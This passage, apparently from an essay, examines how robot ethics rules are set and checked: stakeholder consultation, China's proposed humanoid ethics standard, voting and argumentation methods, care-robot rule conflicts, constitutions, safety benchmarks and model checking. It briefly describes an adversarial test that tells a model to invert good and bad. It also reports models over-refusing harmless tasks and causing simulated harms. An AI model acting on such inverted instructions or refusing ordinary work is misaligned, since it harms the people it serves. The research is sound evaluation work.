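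The same thing could easily happen in a consultation about a care robot. The daughter will probably say yes if a researcher asks whether the robot should phone her when her mother is lying on the floor and refusing help, but she may well say no if asked whether robots should overrule old people who refuse help. A company could therefore get the rule it wanted by choosing which question to ask, so there is good reason to ask both and show participants where their answers conflict.

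Expertise doesn't entitle a panel of 14 people to speak for a country. But in Germany the matter also went to parliament, which in 2021 passed a law on autonomous driving that forbids the accident-avoidance system to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. Voters can hold a parliament responsible for that choice in a way they can't hold a commission or a website.

### A mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots

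A current case in China shows how a government might settle some of these rules for a whole class of devices. On 2 December 2026, two days after the science ministry issued its guidelines for developers, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards, one of them on the ethical design of humanoid robots. Global Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the ethics standard would cover data privacy, algorithms, human–robot interaction, social fairness and accountability. The main proposals are these:

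- A robot identifies itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user can turn off its emotional mode with one touch.
- The user has to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.
- Robots may not encourage emotional dependence, and there are limits on "excessive" emotional companionship.
- Data collection requires informed consent, and the robot protects privacy automatically in private settings.
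- The robot encrypts biometric data, and people must erase everything on it irreversibly when they scrap it.
- Each robot has a unique identifier that nobody can tamper with.

Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) says the first rule requires the robot's identity to be revealed when someone switches it on. Xinhua's Chinese report says the reminder must be continuous. A single announcement might be enough for most users, but someone with dementia could forget it within hours.

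Most of the proposals also defer the hard moral question. People will disagree about how much companionship is excessive for a widow who sees nobody else on weekdays. They may also disagree about whether helping her out of the bath counts as intimate contact. If it does, the drafters will have to decide whether her confirmation is valid on a day when she doesn't know where she is. A robot that automatically turns off its camera in the bathroom protects her privacy but can't see her if she falls, which she might easily do there.

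Some reports make the plan sound more advanced than it is. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), for example, calls it "draft rules". The ministry's notice, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), covers nine projects still awaiting approval. It names only the electrical safety standard and puts the full list in an attachment. According to N1, officials were asking whether drafting should begin, and each project has 18 months to produce a draft once approved. If the ethics project were approved immediately, the 18 months would end around mid-2028.

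The notice gave people a week to comment, from 3 to 9 December. That is very short, especially for families and carers who don't follow the ministry's announcements. When the ministry consulted on a general guideline for humanoid standards in August, it allowed 30 days, from 25 August to 23 September, according to Xinhua. The short period matters less if the public gets a proper chance to comment on the draft. Chinese rules for mandatory standards do require a public consultation at that stage, but the drafters will already have chosen the definitions.

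N1 lists the main drafters as the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Peking University and three robot makers: UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot. It makes sense to include manufacturers because they know what their robots can detect and what a rule would cost, but they also have a financial interest in where the limits are set. In June 2026, for example, a UBTECH brand launched a humanoid with hair that can be styled, so the company has a stake in how prominently a robot must show that it isn't human.

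N1 names no organisation of patients, carers or older people among the main drafters. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, enterprises and "industry users" had earlier developed the overall system of standards for humanoids. "Industry users" probably means businesses that buy robots, whose concerns differ from those of the people who live with the robots.

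Xinhua describes the ethics standard as a uniform minimum. That would leave room for the kind of consultation that Townsend and colleagues want, because users and carers could still add stricter rules for their own device, but they couldn't agree to looser ones. A user who enjoyed a very affectionate robot might not be allowed to have one, even if she understood that it was a machine.

### Different settings for different homes

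Letting a robot's priorities vary from place to place would avoid imposing a single answer. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) object to giving every robot the majority's values because this can wrong a group with a different culture. They also doubt that makers can afford to write separate rules for every region. They cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car to local norms would take nearly 200 rules, ranked in several orders, and a nationwide public consultation.

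Their alternative is a robot with an adjustable character. In their simulation, a care robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It can report this to a remote care worker, remind her again, or record the missed dose and wait for the next one. Reporting puts her health first, recording respects her choice, and reminding her again is a compromise that stops working if the robot repeats it endlessly.

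The robot starts with two fixed rules. It must obey the user, and it must report a dose that she has acknowledged but not taken. Three adjustable numbers set the weight it gives to her autonomy, the weight it gives to her wellbeing and the risk it will accept. It may break a fixed rule only if those settings allow it and an expert's judgements of similar cases support the exception. Two homes could therefore buy the same robot and get different behaviour from it.

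This is a sensible way to deal with differences between homes, but it doesn't resolve disagreements within one. If the woman wants a high setting for autonomy and her daughter wants a high setting for wellbeing, someone still has to choose the numbers. A similar difficulty is that the stored judgements all came from one practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care, so some of that person's opinions would affect every home, whatever its settings.

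### Voting

When people have to share one rule, they can vote on it. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, automate this with data from the Moral Machine. They model each person's preferences from that person's answers, then combine the models of 1.3 million people into one. When a new dilemma comes up, the program picks the option that the combined model predicts would win a vote, so no one has to vote at the time.

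A vote always produces an answer and treats the participants equally. But the answer can depend on whether people vote on the rule or on the reasons for it. Suppose the nurse, the daughter and the woman agree that the robot should call for help against a person's wishes only if a blow to the head usually needs medical attention and usually makes a refusal unreliable. They then vote.

| Voter | Needs attention? | Makes refusal unreliable? | Call against her wishes? |
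|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daughter | Yes | No | No |
| Woman | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them is being logical. The daughter thinks a doctor should look at any blow to the head, but she trusts her mother's "no" even when her mother is dazed. The woman thinks most bumps are harmless, but admits that she wouldn't trust anything she said while concussed. Each reason for calling has majority support, and together they require the robot to call, yet a majority opposes calling. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is a problem for methods that ask stakeholders to agree on reasons first and then derive the rule, because most stakeholders may reject the resulting rule.

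Voting also ignores how much each person has at stake. The woman has one vote out of three on what happens on her own kitchen floor, and a son who visits at Christmas would have the same. Ramanayake and Nallur's worry about the majority's values applies to a family as well as to a country.

### Weighing arguments with Jiminy

Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre propose comparing stakeholders' arguments instead of counting their votes. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2019) describes a component that stores the norms of each stakeholder, such as the maker, the user and the legal system. When these norms recommend different actions, the component uses formal argumentation to look for a decision.

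In formal argumentation, a program treats each argument as a point and draws an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. The program accepts any argument that nothing attacks, then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If two arguments attack only each other, the program leaves both undecided.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2023), a later version written with Pere Pardo, tries three methods in order. For example, suppose a smart home has a sensor on the front door, and the woman who lives there has early dementia. The door opens at three in the morning. Her daughter's norm is that the home should tell her if her mother goes out at night. The woman's norm is that the home shouldn't report her movements unless she is in danger. The arguments for and against telling the daughter attack each other, so the program can't decide.

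The program first checks whether any other stakeholder's argument breaks the tie. The maker might have pointed out that strong wind can trigger the sensor, so an open door doesn't prove that anyone went out. On a windy night, this argument attacks the daughter's and nothing attacks it in return, so the program accepts it and rejects the daughter's. No remaining argument then attacks the woman's, and the home stays silent.

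Now suppose it is a calm night in January and a camera on the porch shows the woman walking away in her nightdress. The maker's argument no longer applies, so the program combines norms from different people. The nurse has said that being outdoors in freezing weather without a coat counts as danger, and the woman's own norm makes an exception for danger. Together these produce a new argument, which neither of them had stated, that her objection doesn't apply, so the home notifies her daughter.

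In June the nurse's norm wouldn't apply, so the tie would remain. The program only then uses its last method, a rule about whose norms take priority in which circumstances. The rule might put the resident before her family except when a doctor has recorded that she gets lost. Under that rule the home would stay silent for a woman who goes out to look at her roses, but would alert the daughter of a woman who had twice been found by the police.

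This has advantages over voting. Ten relatives who make the same argument count no more than one, and the program can explain its decision by showing which argument defeated which. In January it also defeated the woman's objection with her own exception, which is easier to justify to her than outvoting her.

The priority rule is the weak point because it decides the cases in which no argument wins, and people who disagree about the device will disagree about the priorities too. The method also depends on someone translating people's views into formal norms, so people who explain themselves clearly will end up with better arguments in the program than those who can't. Liao and colleagues offer a formal design rather than a trial with families, so it is unclear how often the first two methods would be enough in practice.

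### Who is missing, and what makes the result legitimate

These methods can use only the views of people who are consulted. Bystanders are easy to leave out because they don't buy the device and may not know it exists. The smart home's camera also films the postman and the neighbour's children. A care robot may record a home carer's work for several hours a week, and if the family dismisses her because of a recording, the robot's rules will have affected her more than they affect most of the people who wrote them. The Chinese standard will have to specify whether informed consent is required from visitors like her or only from the owner.

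Almost everyone is a bystander to driverless cars. A maker can't consult every pedestrian, but it can recruit people who are unlikely to own such a car, including children's groups and people who use wheelchairs. The maker of a care robot could ask home carers, who see many households and know what visitors dislike.

People with dementia are harder to include. A participant may forget what she agreed to two days earlier, and an abstract question about a future robot may mean nothing to her. Asking only her family is risky because relatives have interests of their own. Her daughter, for example, may worry less if the home reports everything. Researchers can hold shorter sessions, bring the actual robot and watch how she reacts when it speaks to her. They can also ask her early in the illness, while she can still explain what matters to her.

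An early answer creates another problem if she later seems to want something else. Suppose she said at 70 that no robot should pretend to be fond of her, but at 78 she smiles whenever one does. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier, competent wishes should usually govern her care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the person as she is now for the sake of values she no longer remembers. A consultation can record both wishes, but the stakeholders will still have to decide which one the robot should follow.

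Since lasting disagreement is likely, it seems too much to require that everyone accept the rules before they can be legitimate. Norman Daniels and James Sabin addressed a similar problem in medicine, where insurers have to refuse some treatments although people disagree about which. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they argue that such decisions can be legitimate if the decision-makers publish their reasons and people looking for fair terms could accept those reasons as relevant. People must also be able to challenge a decision and get it revised, and somebody must make sure that these conditions are met.

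The Moral Machine fails the first condition because it collected people's choices but not their reasons. The German commission published its reasons, and parliament can change the law that followed. For the Chinese standard, it will matter whether the drafters explain how they defined "excessive" companionship and whether they answer the comments they receive.

A company consulting about a care robot could meet these conditions without a large budget. It could publish R3 with the reasons for each clause, and give the woman, her nurse and her home carer a way to challenge it after they have lived with the robot. That wouldn't make up for leaving them out at the start, but people who couldn't follow a discussion about an imaginary robot may have clear opinions about a real one after three months. Someone outside the company would need the power to make it answer their challenge, or the challenge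 would be worthless.

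## Whether rules can be written for situations nobody foresaw

People may learn which of a robot's rules are wrong by living with it for three months. Researchers found two faults in the ALMI care robot's rules without such a trial, by checking the rules with software. Both involve situations the rules don't seem to take into account.

### A fall and a fire

R3 forbids the robot from calling emergency support within four minutes of a fall unless the user agrees, while R2 requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Each rule makes sense alone, but a user could easily slip while hurrying towards a burning pan, and the rules would conflict if she didn't agree to a call.

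Suppose she falls at 12:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 forbids a call until 12:04, so the robot's options depend on when the alarm sounds:

| Smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by | R3 permits a call from | Time left to obey both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 12:02 | 12:04 | None |
| 12:01 | 12:03 | 12:04 | None |
| 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:04 | None |
| 12:03 | 12:05 | 12:04 | One minute |
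| 12:04 | 12:06 | 12:04 | Two minutes |

If the alarm sounds in the first two minutes, the robot will break a rule whatever it does. If it sounds at 12:03, the robot can obey both rules only by waiting a minute while the kitchen burns.

Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules, but as three minutes when they explain the conflict. With a three-minute ban, only an alarm in the first minute would leave no time for a permitted call.

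They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which would leave the robot at least a minute to call whenever the alarm sounded after the fall. A slow robot could still get stuck if the alarm came first. For example, if the alarm sounded 90 seconds before the fall and the robot hadn't called yet, the ban would cover the 30 seconds it had left.

### The unconscious user

The second fault is more serious. The measure humanAssents is "false" both when the woman refuses a call and when she has knocked herself out and can't agree to one. R3 treats the two cases alike and forbids the call. Calinescu and colleagues say that the robot could therefore never call for an unresponsive person. This is slightly too strong, because the ban ends after four minutes, but R3 doesn't require a call even then.

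They add a new measure, userResponsive. The robot asks "Are you okay?" and a neural network checks for a response. Together with the shorter ban, this produces a repaired rule, R3′. It still requires a call within four minutes of a fall, but it has a new exception:

`unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute`

The exception now applies only to someone who responds and doesn't agree. If the woman is unconscious, the robot has to call within four minutes. It would also call if a deaf woman had taken out her hearing aids and didn't notice the question, but that is a much better mistake than leaving an unconscious woman on the floor. A groan is harder to deal with, because if the network counts it as a response, the robot treats a badly injured woman as someone who has refused help.

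The repair also reduces the protection a refusal gives. R3 prevented the robot from calling for four minutes after a woman said no. R3′ prevents it for only one minute, even if she still objects. Someone who always refuses help at first, and needs a few minutes to accept it, would lose most of that time.

Shortening the ban removes a logical fault, but how long a refusal should count is an ethical question, so the new rule has to go back to the stakeholders. This follows Calinescu and colleagues' process, in which engineers resolve such faults with the people concerned.

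The stakeholders might well choose a different repair. Any ban shorter than two minutes would leave time to respond to a later smoke alarm, so 90 seconds would also work. An exception for fires would be better. Calinescu and colleagues let a smoke alarm override the ban when they describe how engineers would implement R3′. With that override, the ban could have stayed at four minutes for every fall without a fire.

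### What checking can find

The ALMI rules can illustrate all four kinds of fault that the checking software looks for:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can't obey both R2 and R3 if the user refuses a call and a smoke alarm sounds soon after her fall |
| Redundancy | A rule requiring a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to R2 |
| Insufficiency | R1 sets no limit on postponing a meal reminder, so a robot could obey it and still let the user miss lunch |
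| Over-restrictiveness | R3 forbids a call for an unconscious user, although calling for help is part of the robot's job |

Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares rules in pairs and another that examines the whole set. The second is necessary because three rules can clash even when every pair is compatible. Suppose a robot must call within four minutes of a fall, must never call before speaking to the user, and must not speak to her while she has visitors. If she falls in front of a visitor, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

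Neither tool can show that the rules cover everything. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls a machine ethically complete if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer didn't anticipate. The software looks for conflicts and redundancy by comparing the rules only with each other. It needs a list of the stakeholders' concerns to look for insufficiency and a list of the robot's purposes to look for over-restrictiveness, and people have to write both lists.

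Suppose the woman has a heart attack in her armchair. She isn't on the floor, so R3 never applies. The software could have found this gap if somebody had listed the case as a concern. Otherwise, it could check the rules and find nothing wrong. The tools are therefore very useful for working out the consequences of concerns people have raised, but they can't identify cases that people have missed.

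A rule can still be complete in the narrow sense that it covers every combination of the facts it uses. Troquard and colleagues translate the curtains rule into logic with three facts that the robot senses: whether the user has asked it to open the curtains, whether she is dressed and whether she is highly distressed. Once she has asked, the other two facts can combine in four ways, and the rule specifies what the robot should do in each. But in a shared room, the robot could open the curtains while the woman in the next bed is undressed, because none of the three facts is about her.

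Alan Turing thought in 1950 that nobody could write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. His example was a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, which does not cover a fault that shows both at once. One could add a rule to stop in that case, as the safest choice, but Turing expected this to cause another difficulty later.

Prohibitions work better in unforeseen situations than instructions do. Nallur points out that a constraint specifies what must not happen, whereas a rule usually specifies what to do in a particular context. A limit on how hard the robot's arm may press on a person works even in rooms the engineers didn't foresee, but it won't make the robot help the woman in the armchair.

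### Vague words and fuzzy logic

People may foresee a situation and still describe it vaguely. The curtains rule depends on whether the user is "undressed" and "highly distressed", but the robot needs a way to decide whether a woman in a nightdress counts as undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

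The user scores each type of garment by how much it counts towards being dressed. In one example, a dress scores 1, nightwear 0.8, a skirt or trousers 0.5, a top 0.4, socks or a hat 0.1 and jewellery 0. She also sets a threshold, in this case 0.8. The program adds up the scores for what she is wearing but counts each type of garment only once, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. She counts as dressed in a blouse and skirt, which total 0.9, but not in a skirt alone.

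For distress, the robot uses the woman's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A reading can belong partly to two categories, so a fast pulse might be partly "medium" and partly "high". Each fuzzy rule connects one combination of categories to low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The weight of a rule is the degree to which its worst-fitting reading matches. The program then takes a weighted average:

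D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the distress value that rule i gives and wᵢ is the rule's weight. Assadi and Inverardi report a result of 0.635 but leave out the arithmetic. If only rules for medium and high distress contributed, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would produce it:

(0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635

With the threshold for "highly distressed" set at 0.6, the robot opens the curtains. In this reconstruction, however, the woman's readings fit medium distress slightly better than high distress.

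The calculation replaces a vague word with a sharp boundary, so the curtains stay closed at 0.59 and open at 0.61. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because the curve for high distress dominates above it, but the shape of a curve is a poor reason to expose someone to view from the street. The stakeholders had already resolved the dilemma between the user's privacy and her wishes when they let distress override privacy. Fuzzy logic only helps the robot decide which part of their rule applies, although Assadi and Inverardi present it as a way to resolve the dilemma.

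Letting the user score her own clothes is a good idea, because people have different standards of modesty. But the scores cover only the clothes on the list. If she comes out of the bath wearing a large towel, the program has no score for it, and if it treated the towel like a hat, she would count as undressed. A fever could also raise her pulse and temperature without upsetting her. The method deals with borderline cases of things people have already thought of. It is also a worked example and not a trial with users, so it is unclear how often the scores would match what people want.

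### Ranked rules for driverless cars

Engineers can also rank rules instead of writing an exception for every clash. Andrea Censi and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for driverless cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each possible path gets a score for how badly it would break each rule, which is zero if it obeys the rule. One path is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-priority rule.

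Suppose a broken-down delivery van blocks the lane ahead of a driverless car. To pass it, the car has to cross a solid line, and a cyclist is coming the other way. The car has three rules, in this order: don't hit people, don't cross a solid line, don't delay the passenger.

| Path | Speed at which it hits a person | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out now | 20 km/h | 40 metres | None |
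| Pull out after the cyclist passes | 0 | 40 metres | Half a minute |
| Wait for a tow truck | 0 | 0 | An hour |

The first rule forbids pulling out now. The second favors waiting for the tow truck, so the car sits behind the van for an hour. In a strict ranking, even a trivial breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If the engineers ranked the rule against delay above the rule against crossing the solid line, the car would pass once the cyclist had gone, but it would also cross solid lines to save a few seconds in ordinary traffic. If they left those two rules unranked, the rulebook wouldn't determine which of the two safe paths to take, and some other part of the software would have to.

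A ranking helps because nobody has to list the situations in advance. The engineers in this example don't need to have thought of broken-down vans, as long as the car can score each path. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system that uses a similar method for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. Its planning software labels each possible plan with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people or following the Rules of the Air. The system then compares the plans using a ranking that depends on the context, and accepts a violation only if every other option is worse.

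But the ranking can compare only harms that somebody has included. Suppose firefighters have laid a hose across the road. Driving over it hits nobody, crosses no line and causes no delay, so it gets a perfect score on all three rules. The engineers would have to add a rule about hoses, or a more general one about interfering with emergency workers, which would be much harder for the car to score.

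### Rules in ordinary language

A broad rule such as "don't interfere with emergency workers" is easy for a person to understand. In 2009 roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Large neural networks can now take instructions in English, so engineers can give a robot a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that is added before each request to the network. The network interprets words such as "undressed", so engineers don't have to score whether a person wearing a towel meets the definition. This makes constitutions the most promising kind of rule for unforeseen situations.

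Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind. They built a benchmark called ASIMOV, partly from images that robots and people had recorded in homes and offices during everyday tasks. A neural network suggested a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the picture to match. The network then wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other questions came from hospital reports of injuries and from ethical dilemmas, including some in science fiction. The full collection contains nearly three million instructions, of which people labelled 1,140.

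The main measure is "alignment", the percentage of the model's answers that match those human labels. The model is given a scene and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Random answers score about 50%. Alignment measures only how well the model judges instructions, so it doesn't show how safely a robot moves.

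Sermanet and colleagues also automated the search for exceptions. A model takes a rule, generates a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law might prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm. Stakeholders did much the same thing when they added defeaters to the curtains rule, but in this method a model supplies both the situation and the amendment.

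Five rounds of amendment raised the alignment of one 32-line constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, averaged across two tests. In the normal test, the model just answers the questions. In the adversary test, the prompt tells it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution if it has one.

| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversary test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
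| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

In the normal test, the model did better with no rules than with the original 32, and the amended rules beat having no rules by only about three percentage points. This comparison is rough because a model without a constitution is asked a different, vaguer question. The gain was larger in the adversary test, where a model without rules has nothing to stop it from reversing its answers. Adding exceptions automatically does not always improve rules, since amendment made Asimov's laws worse.

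The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal test. It gives little guidance about chainsaws or wet floors, so most of that score must reflect what the model already knew. Longer constitutions generally did better in the adversary test, which suggests that detailed rules matter most when engineers can't rely on the model's own judgement.

But detailed rules are hard for people to check. The 32-line constitution grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 34,000 in five rounds. The constitution with the highest average, 84.3%, has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. A nurse could read R3 in a minute and object to it, but she couldn't realistically review amendments of that length. Automatic amendment makes the rules much less readable, and readability was one of the main reasons for having explicit rules.

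The network can also apply a sensible rule badly. In a live demonstration, it rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues note that some people would agree. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which could be reasonable in a hospital but would make a robot useless in most homes.

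Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that the model needs common sense to interpret whatever rules it has. Rules in English can therefore cover situations that R3 can't, but only because the network uses its own judgement where the rules are incomplete. A robot told to look after the woman might well call for help when she collapsed in her armchair, but her daughter couldn't tell from reading the constitution whether it would.

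### Newer models with written rules

These results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Newer models are much more capable, but their developers still don't expect to list every rule. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier generation of its robot models, calls the common-sense constraints of human surroundings "innumerable".

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested whether newer models could follow simple written rules about a robot's body. Under one rule, each arm can lift up to 10 kilograms, objects from 10 to 20 kilograms need both arms, and the robot can't lift anything heavier. The model sees a picture and has to point to the objects that the rule allows. Across 164 combinations of rules and pictures, models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

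When they only had to recognise danger, the largest model versions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in a written scenario about 92% of the time. Applying a rule to a picture was much harder, because the model had to judge how heavy an object was or how it would hang from a gripper. The rule writers had foreseen these situations, so a more complete set of rules wouldn't have prevented the failures.

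In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human for help when uncertain, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Asking for help matters most for unforeseen situations. The company calls one of the new models its safest for robotics so far, but humanoid.guide cautions that the announcement's claims are the company's own. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, adds that a good score doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

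*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for newer models on RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a physical robot arm. Some tasks include a surprise, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket while the robot is putting a dumbbell into it. Others depend on memory, as when a person tells the robot to move a pan that is heating up and then asks it to hand her the pan.

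Zhu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Without added safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The second case counts as harm even if nothing spills, because the study includes potential harm. The highest rate matches ten harmful results in 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks. Even so, very capable models made mistakes that most adults would avoid.

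Zhu and colleagues then gave each model a written safety policy and added a second model to check the task, each action and each irreversible step against the same policy. Harm rates fell for all six models, and four of them caused no harm in the physical tasks. This is encouraging evidence for rules in ordinary language, but the team added the policy and the checks together, so the overall fall doesn't show how much the rules contributed. The same team also wrote both the policy and the tasks, so the people writing the rules already knew about situations such as the one with the cat.

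Other tests cover even fewer situations. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes software for running such evaluations, demonstrates its safety test with four unsafe instructions, and a robot in a home could encounter that many hazards in one morning.

### Rules for a restricted setting

Supporters of built-in rules can reply that a device needs rules only for the place where it works. Nallur suggests ethics for particular domains as an intermediate step, because people expect different behaviour from a driverless car and a healthcare robot. Susan Leigh Anderson relies on the same idea when she argues that a machine's ethical theory needn't be complete.

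The reply is convincing for simple devices. A robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor might need to know only ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone is in its way or a door is open. Ten facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a team could review the robot's response to every one. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations. Software could still confirm that each had a response, but there would be too many for people to judge whether every response was right.

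Restricting a robot's tasks doesn't restrict what happens around it. A patient could collapse beside a robotic linen trolley, for example. However, the makers can add a rule that the robot must stop and contact a member of staff if no other rule applies. The robot then has a response to every situation, and in a hospital corridor it is usually a good one, because staff are nearby and a stationary trolley does little harm unless it blocks a fire exit.

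This fallback works less well in a home. If the robot is helping the woman to her feet when something unexpected happens, stopping could leave her hanging from its arm. The robot also has to detect that something unexpected has happened. If she collapses in her armchair, its sensors may register only that she is sitting down, as she does every afternoon, so it would not contact anyone.

Makers can also gradually improve the rules after release, as has happened with building codes. If a robot misses a heart attack, they can add a rule about people who stop moving in chairs and send it to every other robot. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting rules to new users and settings as an unsolved problem, partly because engineers would have to preserve the guarantees they established before the robot went into use. The new rule would also come too late for the first woman to collapse in her armchair,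 so a maker shouldn't sell a robot as a substitute for someone who looks in on her.

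## Whether a device can be shown to obey its rules

A maker that adds a rule about people who stop moving in chairs also has to find out whether its robots obey the rule. Engineers could ask an actor to sit down, slump and keep still, and see whether the robot calls for help. A robot that passes 50 such trials might still fail the 51st, perhaps because it was on its charger when the actor slumped. Model checking can remove this kind of doubt, because a program checks every situation that a model of the robot can reach. How well the result applies to a real robot in a kitchen depends on what the model leaves out.

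### Checking the consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine, the Bristol component that simulates a robot's possible actions and picks the one least dangerous to humans. Until then, the evidence for the engine came from trials with small wheeled robots. The researchers rewrote the engine in Java because their model checker runs a Java program down every path it can take. The prototype took less than a week.

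The rewritten engine filters the available actions twice. It first keeps only those with the lowest total danger to the humans. If A is the set of available actions and D(a) is the danger that action a poses to the humans, the engine keeps:

{a ∈ A : D(a) ≤ D(a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

It applies the same filter again to the remaining actions, this time using the danger to the robot.

The checker needs a finite number of situations, so the researchers replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

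The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but humans still sometimes fell into the hole. In some situations the hole was between the robot and a human, and the robot would have fallen in on the way.

The researchers therefore checked a weaker property. They made the simulated surroundings tell the robot two facts, whether a human was in danger and whether the robot had a safe path to that human. In simplified notation, the property is:

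□((danger ∧ safe path) → □¬fallen)

The box means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the robot ever believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never later believe that she has fallen in. The checker confirmed this for both humans.

A second tool, which calculates probabilities, then showed that the first human never fell in but the second did 71.9% of the time. This is consistent with the proof, because the property applies only when the robot has a safe path. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal, and from there the hole was between it and the second human. A customer told only that the makers had proved the robot saves people whenever it has a safe path would probably be surprised that the second human fell in so often.

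The property also holds partly by luck. If both humans were in danger and the robot could reach either, it would have to leave one at risk. That never happened on this grid because the robot always made its first move, to the far corner, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. The researchers say the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole.

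A second experiment avoided these problems by checking the engine without any surroundings. The researchers gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the checker covered them all. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. It also proved that the engine sends the robot into the hole only if every other action would do the same or would harm the human.

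This is a much stronger result, because it doesn't depend on the size of the grid or on anyone's first move. But it takes the predictions as given. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a human will turn away from the hole, the engine can choose correctly and still let her fall in.

### An aircraft that may break a lower rule

*Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster, 2016) covers a device that sometimes has to break a rule. The device is an unmanned aircraft, and the program ETHAN ranks its emergency plans by the principles they would violate.

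Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, repeat the definitions from that work. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the aircraft's program treats it as unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. For example, φ might be "nobody on the ground is hurt". An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed.

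Dennis and colleagues summarise what the group proved in an early version of the work, published in 2013. The program carries out a plan it has identified as unethical only if it has no ethical plan. If every plan violates some principle, it selects the least unethical one.

Suppose the aircraft's engine fails and its software finds three places to land:

| Plan | Worst violation the program expects | Rank of violation |
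|---|---|---|
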